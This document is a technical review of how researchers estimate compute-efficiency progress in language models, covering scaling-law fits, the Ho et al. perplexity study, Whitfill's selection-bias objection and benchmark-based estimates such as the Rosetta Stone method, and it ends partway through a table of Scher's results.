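# Measuring compute-efficiency progress in frontier AI from public results and developer reports

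## What compute efficiency means and what measuring it requires

Compute efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute, meaning the arithmetic done to train a model. It has risen for as long as anyone has measured it. As researchers find better architectures, training procedures and data, the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls substantially over time. This fall is compute-efficiency progress, which much of the literature calls "algorithmic progress" or "software progress".

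Nobody outside the leading companies knows precisely how fast compute efficiency is improving. According to an overview in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, the error bars on published estimates for language models range from roughly 1.1 to 300 times a year. Much of that spread comes from missing data, but some comes from people using the same name for different measurements, so the definitions need care.

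### Compute, loss and scaling laws

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For language models, a good approximation is C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training text. Each token takes about two operations per parameter in the forward pass through the model, and about four more in the backward pass, which computes how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10^24 FLOP. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so N counts only those active parameters.

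Measuring compute in operations instead of dollars excludes the effect of cheaper chips. The two measures can give very different results. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that the number of operations needed to reach one standard of image recognition had fallen by a factor of 10, while entrants in a public competition cut the dollar cost of reaching the same standard by a factor of 184. Better hardware, cheaper cloud services and fuller use of each chip all helped lower the dollar cost.

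Loss measures a model's average error in predicting the next token, so lower is better. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. A model that always assigns the right token a probability of one in four has a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that ties loss to parameters, data or compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from a version that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

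L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain however large the model and dataset became, since text is never fully predictable. The second term is the error due to a finite model, and the third is the error due to finite data. Researchers fit the constants to a set of training runs. Because both error terms shrink as powers of N and D, each further reduction of the same size in loss takes more compute than the one before. Each training recipe has its own curve of loss against compute, and a better recipe reaches the same loss with less compute.

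### Gains, effective compute and halving times

Suppose a model reaches some benchmark score after a training run of 10^25 FLOP, and a year later another developer's model reaches the same score with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Compute efficiency has improved by a factor of 4.

Compute-equivalent gain is the general term for the factor by which compute would have to grow under the old method to match the new one. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes how to estimate it. Researchers train one model as well as possible with compute C but without the new technique, and another with the same C and the new technique. They then estimate C′, the compute the old method would have needed to match the second model's higher performance. The gain is C′/C.

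Effective compute is actual training compute multiplied by this gain. In the example, a run of 10^25 FLOP with the newer methods is equivalent to 4 × 10^25 FLOP with the older ones. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* compares this to adjusting dollars for inflation. Effective compute therefore needs a stated reference method, just as an inflation-adjusted price needs a base year.

The gain also depends on the test. One technique in the survey was InstructGPT, in which OpenAI fine-tuned a model on examples of people following instructions. Davidson and colleagues put its gain above 3,900 for following instructions and above 130 on some other language benchmarks, and found no gain on many more. A gain can also be scale-dependent, meaning that its size changes with the amount of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines the gain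 as a function of compute, f(C), so any single published multiplier is its value at one point.

Some authors report progress as an annual factor and others as a halving time. If the compute requirement falls by a factor of g each year, it halves every 12 × ln 2 / ln g months.

| Annual factor | Halving time | Time for a 100-fold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 20.5 months | 11.4 years |
| 2 | 12 months | 6.6 years |
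| 3 | 7.6 months | 4.2 years |
| 4 | 6 months | 3.3 years |
| 10 | 3.6 months | 2 years |
| 50 | 2.1 months | 1.2 years |

Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halves every 8.4 months. This is an efficiency gain of about 2.7 times a year, which people usually round to 3.

### A measurement that worked

The cleanest early result comes from image recognition. The neural network AlexNet set off the deep-learning boom in 2012 with its results on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how much compute later networks needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. Their target was 79.1% "top-5" accuracy, meaning the correct label was among the network's five best guesses 79.1% of the time.

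Hernandez and Brown took open-source versions of well-known networks, trained most of them from scratch, and stopped counting compute when each one matched AlexNet's accuracy. They calculated compute by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images per pass through the dataset and the number of passes. AlexNet took 90 passes at 0.77 billion operations per image. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, took 4 passes at 0.39 billion, according to figures from its creators. It needed about 22 times fewer passes and half the operations per image, for a total efficiency gain of 44 times over seven years. This is equivalent to halving the compute needed every 16 months, or improving efficiency roughly 1.7 times a year.

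The design worked because the target was fixed and the compute was known. The networks were also small enough for two people to retrain, and all used the same training photographs, so better data could not explain the gain.

Even so, the 44-fold gain depends on how it is measured. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 passes, and if its creators had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold. Smoothing the learning-rate schedule of the newer networks often raised their measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4, with no meaningful effect on final accuracy. The accuracy target may matter too. Hernandez and Brown found nearly the same rate at a stricter target, with the required compute halving every 17 months, but the short note *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* cites later work on ImageNet in which the halving time differed by a factor of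 ten depending on the accuracy threshold. If results vary this much in such a well-controlled case, estimates for language models should have wide error bars.

### What is missing for frontier language models

Any estimate from public information needs each model's training compute, a measure of its capability, and a date. The date is easy to find, although training may have finished months before the release date.

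Capability is harder to measure. The leading models all score near the top of the benchmarks developers use within a few years at most, so few benchmarks cover both old and new models. Loss would be a more stable measure, but two developers' losses can't be compared directly when they are measured on different text with different tokenizers.

Compute is the most serious gap in public reporting. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of OpenAI's models, describes how the company's disclosures changed. GPT-3 came with a long research paper, GPT-4 with a technical report that withheld the architecture, parameter count and training compute, and later models with scattered launch posts and system cards. Without compute figures, outsiders cannot tell whether a better OpenAI model came from better methods or more compute.

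The pattern goes well beyond OpenAI. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose and found training data and training compute among the most opaque subjects. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, partly because the index changed its criteria and added companies, but some firms did become less transparent. AI21 Labs, one of the more open companies in the index, reported training compute of 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025.

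Outsiders can more easily estimate the training compute of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, even though developers seldom disclose it fully. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) audited the documentation of 41 open-weight and open-source releases. Only two met its strict criterion for disclosing the compute of the final training run, though some of the others gave chip-hours or a compute budget. Of the 41, 37 gave the size of the training data. Since the parameters can be counted, 6ND then gives a fair estimate of pre-training compute, which is why so much of the public evidence comes from open-weight models.

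### The comparison that would settle it

With enough money, compute-efficiency gains can be measured by a simple experiment. Researchers would train models with an old recipe and a new one at the same series of compute budgets, say 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP, using the same data and equal care in tuning, and test all the models in the same way. Plotting loss against compute then gives a curve for each recipe. The horizontal distance between the curves at a given loss is the compute-equivalent gain at that loss. If the distance changes along the curves, the gain is scale-dependent.

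A single pair of runs at one compute budget would show only that the new recipe scores higher. Expressing that gain as a multiple of compute requires knowing how the old recipe's score changes with compute. To find out which parts of the new recipe produced the gain, researchers add ablations, which are runs that change or remove one component and hold the rest fixed. Training both recipes on identical text isolates the effect of the algorithms, and further runs with the newer text would measure what better data adds. Comparisons between published models cannot separate these two effects. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), which estimates compute-equivalent gains from such models, notes that its estimates cannot account for differences in training data.

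Gundlach and colleagues ran an experiment close to the ideal design at MIT, but their transformers had at most 29 million parameters. GPT-3, in 2020, had 175 billion, about 6,000 times as many. The difference in size matters because small experiments can mislead. The Epoch AI overview cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, on innovations that look good at small scale but fail to hold up at large scale.

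To run the comparison at full scale, a developer must pay for a frontier-sized run with a recipe it already knows to be worse. That run can cost more than the new model did. If the efficiency gain is 4, the old recipe needs 4 × 10^25 FLOP to match a new model trained with 10^25, and the developer has no use for the resulting model. Developers do run smaller versions of this experiment to decide what goes into the next model, but they have good commercial reasons to keep the results private. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) accepts that protecting trade secrets sometimes requires limits on disclosure. A table of how much compute each change saves is about as valuable as any trade secret an AI company has, because it would spare competitors the cost of finding out for themselves.

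### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

The AlexNet study measured catch-up progress, which is how fast the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. One developer reaches a capability, others later match it with less compute, and there is a record of both results.

Frontier progress is the increase, due to better methods, in the highest capability reachable with a given compute budget. In the running example, a developer spends the full 10^25 FLOP on the newer methods and gets a model better than any before it. Last year's methods would have needed perhaps 4 × 10^25 FLOP to reach the same level, if the newer methods' advantage is the same at every scale. They might have needed 10^26 or more if they were running into steeply diminishing returns. They might have needed barely more than 10^25 if the lower-compute model got its efficiency from distillation (training on the outputs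 of a larger model), which helps a developer match the larger model but does much less to help surpass it. Nobody ran last year's methods at that size, so no dataset of released models contains this figure. If someone had, the resulting model would be another starting point for measuring catch-up.

Hernandez and Brown defined effective compute by imagining a developer who scales up 2012 models with more compute, the extra parameters and data that go with it, some tuning, and "nothing more clever than that". They guessed that scaling up an early game-playing system until it matched AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more. A catch-up measurement misses these savings because it begins only once someone has reached the capability. They therefore thought their 44-fold figure might badly understate overall progress.

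They nevertheless multiplied a 25-fold efficiency gain up to 2018 by a 300,000-fold growth in the compute of the largest training runs to get a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. This applies a measure of catch-up efficiency to the frontier, and they marked that part of the paper as more speculative than the rest. Later work often does the same with less warning, but *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation that uses effective compute, notes that the concept does not distinguish reaching existing capabilities with less compute from advancing the frontier.

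The usual way to estimate the results of the missing runs is to train small models with the old methods, fit a scaling law, and extrapolate. This is reasonable, but the estimate depends on the scaling law holding over a range where nobody has tested it.

### What depends on the rate

Forecasts of AI capabilities depend mainly on frontier progress. A forecaster who expects training budgets to grow must also estimate how much more each unit of compute will achieve, and errors in that estimate compound every year. Ajeya Cotra's widely read forecast of artificial general intelligence had a median of around 2050. The Epoch AI overview cites the writer Scott Alexander's argument that this date may have been more than a decade too late because Cotra underestimated efficiency progress.

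*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) argues that the biggest spenders will usually encounter a dangerous capability first, and that society can prepare during the interval before actors with less compute can reproduce it. For an actor with a fixed budget of one hundredth of the leader's compute, that interval is a little over four years if the compute required falls 3-fold a year, and about fourteen months if it falls 50-fold a year.

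## Statistical models fitted to published language-model results

Researchers have published test results for language models for more than a decade, often with the sizes of the model and its training set. Although nobody has published a full-scale comparison of old and new training recipes, a statistician with enough of these results can fit a formula for how loss depends on parameters, data and publication date, then estimate how much less compute later models need to reach the same loss. Ho and colleagues did this for models from 2012 to 2023 to get their halving time of about 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months.

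### The forerunner in image recognition

The method began with image models. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) wanted to avoid measuring progress at a single accuracy target, as the AlexNet study had done. Newer methods appear to save more compute when the target is harder, because an old network can reach an easy target with a little extra compute but may need an enormous amount to reach a hard one. Across the targets they tried, the time for the required compute to halve ranged from 7.7 months at 60% accuracy to 0.67 months at 88%.

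"Algorithmic Progress in Computer Vision" instead used all the results at once. It built on an existing dataset of 124 image models and estimated each model's training compute, mostly from its architecture and training schedule. It then fitted a formula in which accuracy depends on effective compute and effective data, both of which grow with the calendar year as well as with the actual inputs. It estimated that the compute needed to reach a given accuracy halved every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months.

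Erdil and Besiroglu report that very different parameter values often fitted the data about equally well. They had too few models to estimate a separate rate of progress for each year, so they assumed a constant rate, but they warn readers not to conclude that progress really was constant. The language-model study makes the same assumption.

### The equation for language models

Ho and colleagues measured performance by perplexity, which is e^L, where L is the loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. They used WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, taken from Wikipedia, and Penn Treebank, taken from newspaper text. Researchers had reported results on these three test sets for years, so the results cover both old and new models.

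The team collected more than 400 models from about 200 papers and ran 25 of the evaluations themselves. Only 231 models had the perplexity, publication date, parameter count and training-set size required by the equation. The team then removed about 50 more by keeping at most three models from any one paper, because a batch of near-identical models would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

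Ho and colleagues start from the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, with N for parameters and D for training data. They assume that better methods have the same effect as a bigger model and a bigger dataset:

N_eff = N × e^(α′(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(β′(Y − Y₀))

Y is the publication date in years and Y₀ is a reference year. The rates α′ and β′ set how quickly a fixed number of parameters, or a fixed amount of data, becomes more valuable. If β′ were 0.7, a dataset of the same size would be worth twice as much each year. Substituting these effective quantities into the scaling law gives the equation that they fitted:

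L = E + (A / N^α_param) × e^(−α_year(Y − Y₀)) + (B / D^β_data) × e^(−β_year(Y − Y₀))

E is the irreducible loss, which Ho and colleagues set to zero in the main version of their model because they could not estimate it precisely from their data. A and B scale the errors due to finite model size and finite data, respectively. Their values differ between the three test sets, but the other four constants are the same for all three.

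| Constant | What it measures | Fitted value (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| α_param | How fast the model-size error shrinks as parameters grow | 0.068 (0.045 to 0.127) |
| α_year | How fast the model-size error shrinks per year at a fixed size | 0.004 (−0.058 to 0.032) |
| β_data | How fast the data error shrinks as the dataset grows | 0.040 (0.023 to 0.062) |
| β_year | How fast the data error shrinks per year with a fixed dataset | 0.036 (−0.002 to 0.080) |

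Dividing each yearly constant by its scaling exponent gives the rate of progress. For data, 0.036/0.040 = 0.9, so the effective size of a fixed dataset doubles every ln 2/0.9 years, or about 9 months. For parameters, 0.004/0.068 is about 0.06, and doubling takes nearly 12 years. Training compute is roughly 6ND, so the two growth rates add up to about 0.96 a year, and effective compute doubles every 8.7 months. The reported doubling time is 8.4 months because it is the median over many resampled versions of the dataset. Its interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to effective compute growing 1.8 to 6.3 times a year.

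On these numbers, nearly all the progress came from using data more efficiently, but the split between data and parameters is too uncertain to be of much use. The intervals for both yearly constants include zero. In the resampled datasets, one constant tended to rise when the other fell, and only their combined effect was reliably positive. According to an article in Epoch AI's newsletter by a study co-author, small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes moved most of the gain from data to parameters, but the total was much more stable.

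### How much the choice of equation matters

Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of the statistical model by leaving out one language model at a time, fitting each version to the rest, and predicting the missing result. The preferred version explained about 91% of the variation in these held-out results. Pooling the ten best versions gave a halving time of 7.8 months, but with a wider interval, from 1.5 to 17.6 months.

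Several reasonable changes made little difference to the central estimate. It was 8.0 months after allowing for the size of each tokenizer's vocabulary, and 8.1 months after allowing for correlation between models from the same paper. The definition of training data mattered more. The main version uses the size of the dataset, regardless of how many times a model passes through it. When the team instead counted all the tokens seen in training and dropped models with an unknown number of passes, the estimate fell to 3.5 months, with an interval of 1.4 to 20.9. When they kept those models and assumed one pass for each, it rose to 9.1 months.

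A simpler equation that used total compute instead of separate terms for parameters and data gave a halving time of only 1 to 5 months. Ho and colleagues had good reason to reject it, because it predicted the held-out results far worse than any other version and it treats a one-parameter model trained on 10^24 tokens as equivalent to a trillion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens.

Training on text that resembles a test can also improve a model's score on it. In one reimplementation of a 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 model, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to a training set of fixed size cut perplexity on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59. Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of progress lowers perplexity by about 10%, so this one change in the data matched nearly four years of progress. Some of that gain must have come from the resemblance between the added text and the test.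 Ho and colleagues expect this problem to affect only a few models in their dataset, and they acknowledge that their 8-month estimate includes gains from better data as well as better algorithms.

### Why compute and time are hard to separate

Over the period the dataset covers, models and training sets grew and methods improved. Ho and colleagues list this as a limitation because it makes the contributions of scale and better methods hard to separate.

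A simplified version of the equation, with only the data term and no irreducible loss, shows how serious the problem can be. Taking logarithms gives

ln L = constant − β ln D − β_year Y

If every laboratory uses the typical dataset size for its year, and that size grows at a rate g, then ln L falls by βg + β_year each year. The published results would then be enough to estimate this sum, but not the two terms separately.

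Suppose datasets grow 2.7-fold a year (g = 1) and ln L falls by 0.08 a year. If β is 0.04, β_year must also be 0.04, and the efficiency gain, which depends on β_year/β, is 2.7 times a year. If β is 0.06, β_year is 0.02 and the gain is only 1.4 times a year. If β is 0.02, β_year is 0.06 and the gain is 20 times a year. All three pairs of values fit the results perfectly.

The real data are not as bad, because models published in the same year vary widely in size. The whole dataset spans more than eight orders of magnitude of compute. Comparing a small university model from 2022 with a large company model from the same year helps estimate the effect of scale, and comparing it with a small model from 2016 helps estimate the effect of time.

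The estimate becomes much less certain with less data. Ho and colleagues also fitted the equation only to models that do not use the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, which left about half the data. The central estimate was 8.8 months, close to the main result, but the 95% interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months, which is also consistent with efficiency having got worse.

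The estimate therefore depends heavily on comparing large and small models from the same year. These models usually come from different laboratories, which differ in other ways besides budget.

### Whitfill's objection

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that the equation gives every laboratory the same efficiency at any given date. This would mean that Anthropic, xAI and a university all had equally efficient methods in 2025. The assumption would do little harm if differences in efficiency between laboratories were unrelated to how much compute they use, but a laboratory decides how large a model to train after seeing how well its methods work, for example in small experiments.

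If laboratories with better methods also use more data, their models do well for both reasons, but of the two, the equation includes only data. The fit therefore overstates the value of data and attributes too little of the improvement over time to better methods, so the estimated rate of progress is too low. If laboratories with better methods use less data, the fit understates the value of data and the estimated rate is too high.

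Whitfill proves that the fit understates progress if dataset size and quality of methods are positively correlated among models from the same period, and overstates it if they are negatively correlated. The theorem assumes that datasets have grown, that more data helps, and that methods have improved. These assumptions are uncontroversial. It also assumes that any negative correlation is too weak to make the fit show that extra data makes models worse. Whitfill's proof covers the version of the statistical model with only a data term, and the same argument applies to parameters.

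Nobody knows whether companies with larger datasets tend to have better or worse methods. They may have better ones, since good data engineering and knowledge of algorithms tend to go together. But a company whose methods let it win with a modest dataset has less reason to pay for a huge one.

Whitfill ran a simulation to see how large the error could be. He took the dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' data and generated artificial losses with a true rate of progress of 45% a year (a continuous rate, equivalent to about 1.6 times a year). He gave the models random differences in the quality of their methods, set the correlation between quality and dataset size, and fitted the simplified equation. The estimated rate was 16.5% a year when the correlation was +0.5 and 93% when it was −0.5.

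The exact numbers depend on how much laboratories are assumed to differ, and Whitfill warns against taking them too seriously. But the simulation shows that a moderate correlation could change the answer by a factor of two or more in either direction. The published confidence intervals do not account for this error because they come from resampling the same models, which have the same correlation. Collecting more models in the same way would not remove it.

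### The gap between 0.04 and 0.37

Whitfill also found evidence that the study may overstate progress. Ho and colleagues' fit put the data exponent, β, at about 0.04, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues, and a later team that reanalysed their work, estimated it at about 0.37 from experiments that held the training method fixed. The rate of progress is β_year divided by β, so an exponent that is too low makes the rate too high. If β should be nine times larger, Whitfill reasons, the study may overstate progress by a factor of about nine. The halving time would then be more than six years, and efficiency would improve by a factor of only about 1.1 a year.

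He describes this as only a first-pass argument, because the two exponents could differ for many reasons other than selection. Ho and colleagues had already offered one such reason. About 80% of their models with known training compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP. In this range, the curve from Hoffmann and colleagues has much the same slope as an older curve from Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, even though the older curve's exponents are far lower. It is therefore hard to distinguish a high exponent from a low one with data mostly from this range.

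The ninefold figure is probably much too large, partly because it changes β without changing β_year. In the simplified equation, the total yearly fall in ln L is βg + β_year, and Whitfill's proof implies that selection leaves this total unchanged. Raising β from 0.04 to 0.37 therefore means lowering β_year from 0.036 to 0.036 − 0.33g, which is negative if datasets grew by more than about 12% a year. They grew far faster. The standard Penn Treebank training set has about a million words, and GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens in 2020. If selection explained the whole gap, β_year would therefore be negative, meaning that methods got worse for a decade.

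The other reason is the missing irreducible loss. The experimental exponent of 0.37 describes only how fast the data error shrinks, while an equation with E set to zero has to describe the whole loss. Suppose the irreducible loss is 1.8 and the data error is 0.4, for a total of 2.2. One percent more data cuts the data error by 0.37% but the total by only about 0.07%, so an equation with no irreducible loss would need an exponent of about 0.07 even without selection. Leaving out the irreducible loss also shrinks β_year by roughly the same proportion, so the ratio of β_year to the data exponent, which gives the rate of progress, hardly changes.

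Ho and colleagues gave this explanation little weight because they got similar exponents when they estimated E from the data. But their estimate of E for WikiText-103 was about zero, so the two equations were nearly the same and the check was weak.

None of this answers Whitfill's main objection. The gap between the exponents is poor evidence for a ninefold error, but a twofold or threefold error in either direction is still entirely possible. In Epoch AI's newsletter, one of Ho's co-authors concedes that the assumption of equal efficiency across laboratories is "clearly false" and calls Whitfill's note "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

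As remedies, Whitfill suggests either running experiments in which researchers control the methods and the compute, or finding something that changed how much compute laboratories used without affecting the quality of their methods. A chip shortage that hit only some laboratories might work, provided it did not also push them to find more efficient methods.

His criticism applies to almost any estimate built from results that laboratories chose to produce, including those based on benchmark indices in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). It also applies to *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), which infers a gain of about 3.5 times a year from the length of tasks that AI systems can complete.

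### The revised interval and the surviving claims

Whitfill also found a bug in Ho and colleagues' code. Epoch AI says fixing it did not change the numbers much. Updated data had a larger effect on the uncertainty. The central estimate is still about 3x per year, but Epoch AI now gives a 95% interval of 1.5x to 64x.

The version Ho and colleagues published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, appears to give the same range in different units. Its abstract reports a halving time of about 8 months with an interval of 2 to 22 months, though it labels this a 90% interval. The estimate from the preferred equation alone fell from 8.4 months to 6.1 months, which is equivalent to efficiency growing nearly fourfold each year. In a footnote, Ho and colleagues say there is reason to be sceptical of the extremely fast rates at the edge of their intervals. People still cite the original interval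 of 5 to 14 months, which is too narrow.

The claim that compute requirements fell substantially is better supported, partly because it does not depend on the equation. Ho and colleagues also directly compared three well-known models with later models that matched their perplexity. The compute needed to match GPT-2 halved about every 6 months, compared with about every 7 for Gopher and every 15 for Megatron-LM. These comparisons use no scaling exponent, so an error in β cannot distort them. However, each uses few models, the halving time varies by a factor of 2.5 with the choice of target, and they measure only catch-up progress.

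Ho and colleagues' other main claim is that scaling contributed more to performance gains than better algorithms did. They attribute 60 to 95% of the gains to scaling and 5 to 40% to algorithms. They calculated these shares by changing one factor at a time in the fitted equation and averaging each factor's effect over every possible order of the changes. A rougher comparison also suggests that scaling contributed more, since the compute used for training doubled about every 6 months while the compute required to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.

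It is uncertain whether scaling contributed more to effective compute than better methods did. Better methods contributed more if the halving time is shorter than 6 months, which even the original interval allows. At the conference version's estimate of 6.1 months, the two contributed almost equally. However, if the bias Whitfill describes makes progress look faster than it was, the case that scaling contributed more is stronger.

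Extrapolating the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total efficiency gain of about 22,000 times, but no comparison in the dataset shows a gain of even 10,000 times. Ho and colleagues caution that some innovations may work only at large scale and others only at small scale. Gundlach and colleagues, who tried to account for the same gain with experiments, argue that much of the apparent trend over time may result from growing compute.

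The transformer is the only innovation whose effect the study estimates in its fitted model. The estimated compute-equivalent gain is 7.2 times, or nearly two years of average progress, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7. Even the lower end would be a major advance. But laboratories that adopted the transformer probably differed from the others in other ways too, so this estimate has the same weakness as the overall rate.

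The study provides little evidence about whether progress was speeding up. Ho and colleagues tested for a change of pace at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020 and found a pronounced difference only for 2017. They did not consider this strong evidence of an acceleration and noted that their data might not reveal a smaller one. The dataset ends in 2023 and covers only pre-training, so the rate of 3 times a year is an average for an earlier period and excludes the post-training used for today's reasoning models. In the newsletter, the study's co-author gives a best guess of about 10 times a year for current progress including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

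## Benchmark scores combined with estimates of training compute

Researchers estimate progress since 2023 from benchmark scores, which reflect post-training as well as pre-training. They compare each model's scores with an estimate of its training compute to work out how quickly the compute needed for a given level of ability has fallen. Most estimate that it falls by more than a factor of 3 each year, but the estimates vary widely.

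### Putting 38 benchmarks on one scale

Benchmarks go out of use so quickly that models released years apart have often never been tested on the same one. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Anson Ho, lead author of the perplexity study, and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind addressed this by estimating model ability and benchmark difficulty together. Google DeepMind paid for the work.

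The team collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out any model with three scores or fewer. It assumed that scores follow

score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at x = 0, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. On a benchmark with D_b = 2 and α_b = 2, GPT-4, with an estimated capability of 1.60, should score 31%, and GPT-5, at 2.65, should score 79%.

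The team then found the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the scores at once. This method can compare two models that share no benchmark if other models have been tested on both sets of benchmarks. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so the team fixed them by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, the capability of the best available model rose by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67.

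One number cannot describe everything a model does. Claude models, for example, do better than the fit predicts on a software-engineering benchmark and worse on one that uses images. But the trend is fairly stable. When the team repeated the fit 100 times with randomly chosen subsets of the benchmarks, the median rate of improvement was 0.54 units a year.

### From capability to compute

To bring in training compute, the Rosetta Stone team assumed that models built with the same recipe follow

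C = k ln F + b

where F is training compute in FLOP. The constant k measures how much capability extra compute buys, and b measures the quality of the recipe. If k is 0.18, ten times as much compute adds 0.18 × ln 10, or about 0.41 units. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k).

Estimating k requires models that differ in compute but share a recipe. The team had enough data for only three such families, all from Meta: LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models each. It then used k to calculate b for other models with known or estimated compute, and fitted a trend to the b values of those that were the most capable when released.

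With the k from the original LLaMA family, 0.18, b rises by 0.30 a year. The compute requirement therefore falls by exp(0.30/0.18) = exp(1.67), or about 5 times a year. The other two families give different answers (the team reports the gains to one significant figure):

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly rise in b (95% interval) | Annual efficiency gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 (0.12 to 0.48) | 5 (2 to 10) |
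| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 (0.05 to 0.47) | 4 (1 to 10) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 (0.24 to 0.49) | 20 (7 to 50) |

A smaller k raises the estimate both by reducing the denominator in exp(Δb/k) and by increasing Δb, because b accounts for the capability that compute does not explain. If capability rises by ΔC a year and ln F rises by g, then Δb = ΔC − kg, and the annual gain is exp(ΔC/k − g). Setting ΔC to 0.60 and g to 1.7 roughly reproduces all three rows of the table. With those values, the annual gain would be 10 times if k were 0.15 and less than 3 times if k were 0.22.

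The average k of the three families is 0.168, which gives the paper's central estimate of about 6× a year. The families' intervals together run from 1× to 50×. The central estimate depends on how capability rises with compute in 12 Llama models, and switching from LLaMA 2 to LLaMA 3.1 moves it from 4× to 20×. The team does not know why LLaMA 3.1 has such a low k and is more suspicious of that value than of the others, but found no strong reason to leave it out.

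The estimate also depends on which models count as leading. When the team followed the most efficient models at each date (those with the highest b) instead of the most capable, the central estimate rose to a factor of 9 per year, with a range of 3 to 40.

Estimating k within families has an advantage over the perplexity study because it measures the effect of compute without comparing laboratories whose methods differ. Whitfill's objection therefore does not apply to that step. However, the team has to assume that Meta's k holds for every other developer and that k stays the same as recipes improve. The second assumption rules out scale-dependent gains.

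### Other routes through the same data

In an appendix, the team avoided relying on 12 models by drawing one line through every model with a compute estimate, whatever its recipe. This gave a k of 0.22, which implies a gain of only 2.7 times a year (1.1 to 6.5) among the most capable models. This k is almost certainly too high, because later models had better recipes as well as more compute, and fitting a line without accounting for date attributes the gains from both to compute.

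Adding the release date to the regression ought to correct this. The estimate then rises to 20 times a year, with a 95% interval of 7 to 40. In this version, capability rises by 0.37 units a year at fixed compute, which implies a k of about 0.12. Like the perplexity study, the regression does not cleanly separate the effect of compute from that of better methods. Almost all the difference between the estimates of 3 and 20 times a year comes from the change in k from 0.22 to 0.12.

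The team also tried a direct method that needs no k. They sorted models into overlapping capability bands 0.3 units wide. Within each band, they started with the first model that had a compute estimate and looked for later models that used less compute than any before them. If a band had at least three such models, a line through them gave the rate. The median across ten bands was a factor of 10 per year, but individual bands ranged from 2 to 400. The bands from 1.3 to 1.6 and from 1.4 to 1.7 cover mostly the same range, but the first gave 300 and the second gave 10.

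Short gaps between releases cause some of this instability. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and used around a fifth of the training compute. Compounded over twelve months, that fivefold gain would be 5^12, or about 244 million times a year. The team considers the direct method less reliable than its main one and uses it only as a check.

### Scher's catch-up estimate

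Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), disagrees with that ranking because the direct method uses far more than 12 models. MIRI is concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Scher's own analysis for MIRI, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), relies mainly on a similar method.

Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each score from 5 to 65, in steps of 5, he listed the models that reached at least that score with less training compute than any earlier model that had done so. He then fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute against release date. This method measures catch-up progress. Scher included distilled models, which the Rosetta Stone team left out of its main estimate.

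The table below gives the results for the scores he used in his weighted average. The last column shows how much the result changes when he drops any one of the record-setting models.

| Score | Record-setting models | Period | Annual fall in compute | Range with one model dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | Mar 2023 to Aug 2025 | 16-fold | 9 to 22 |
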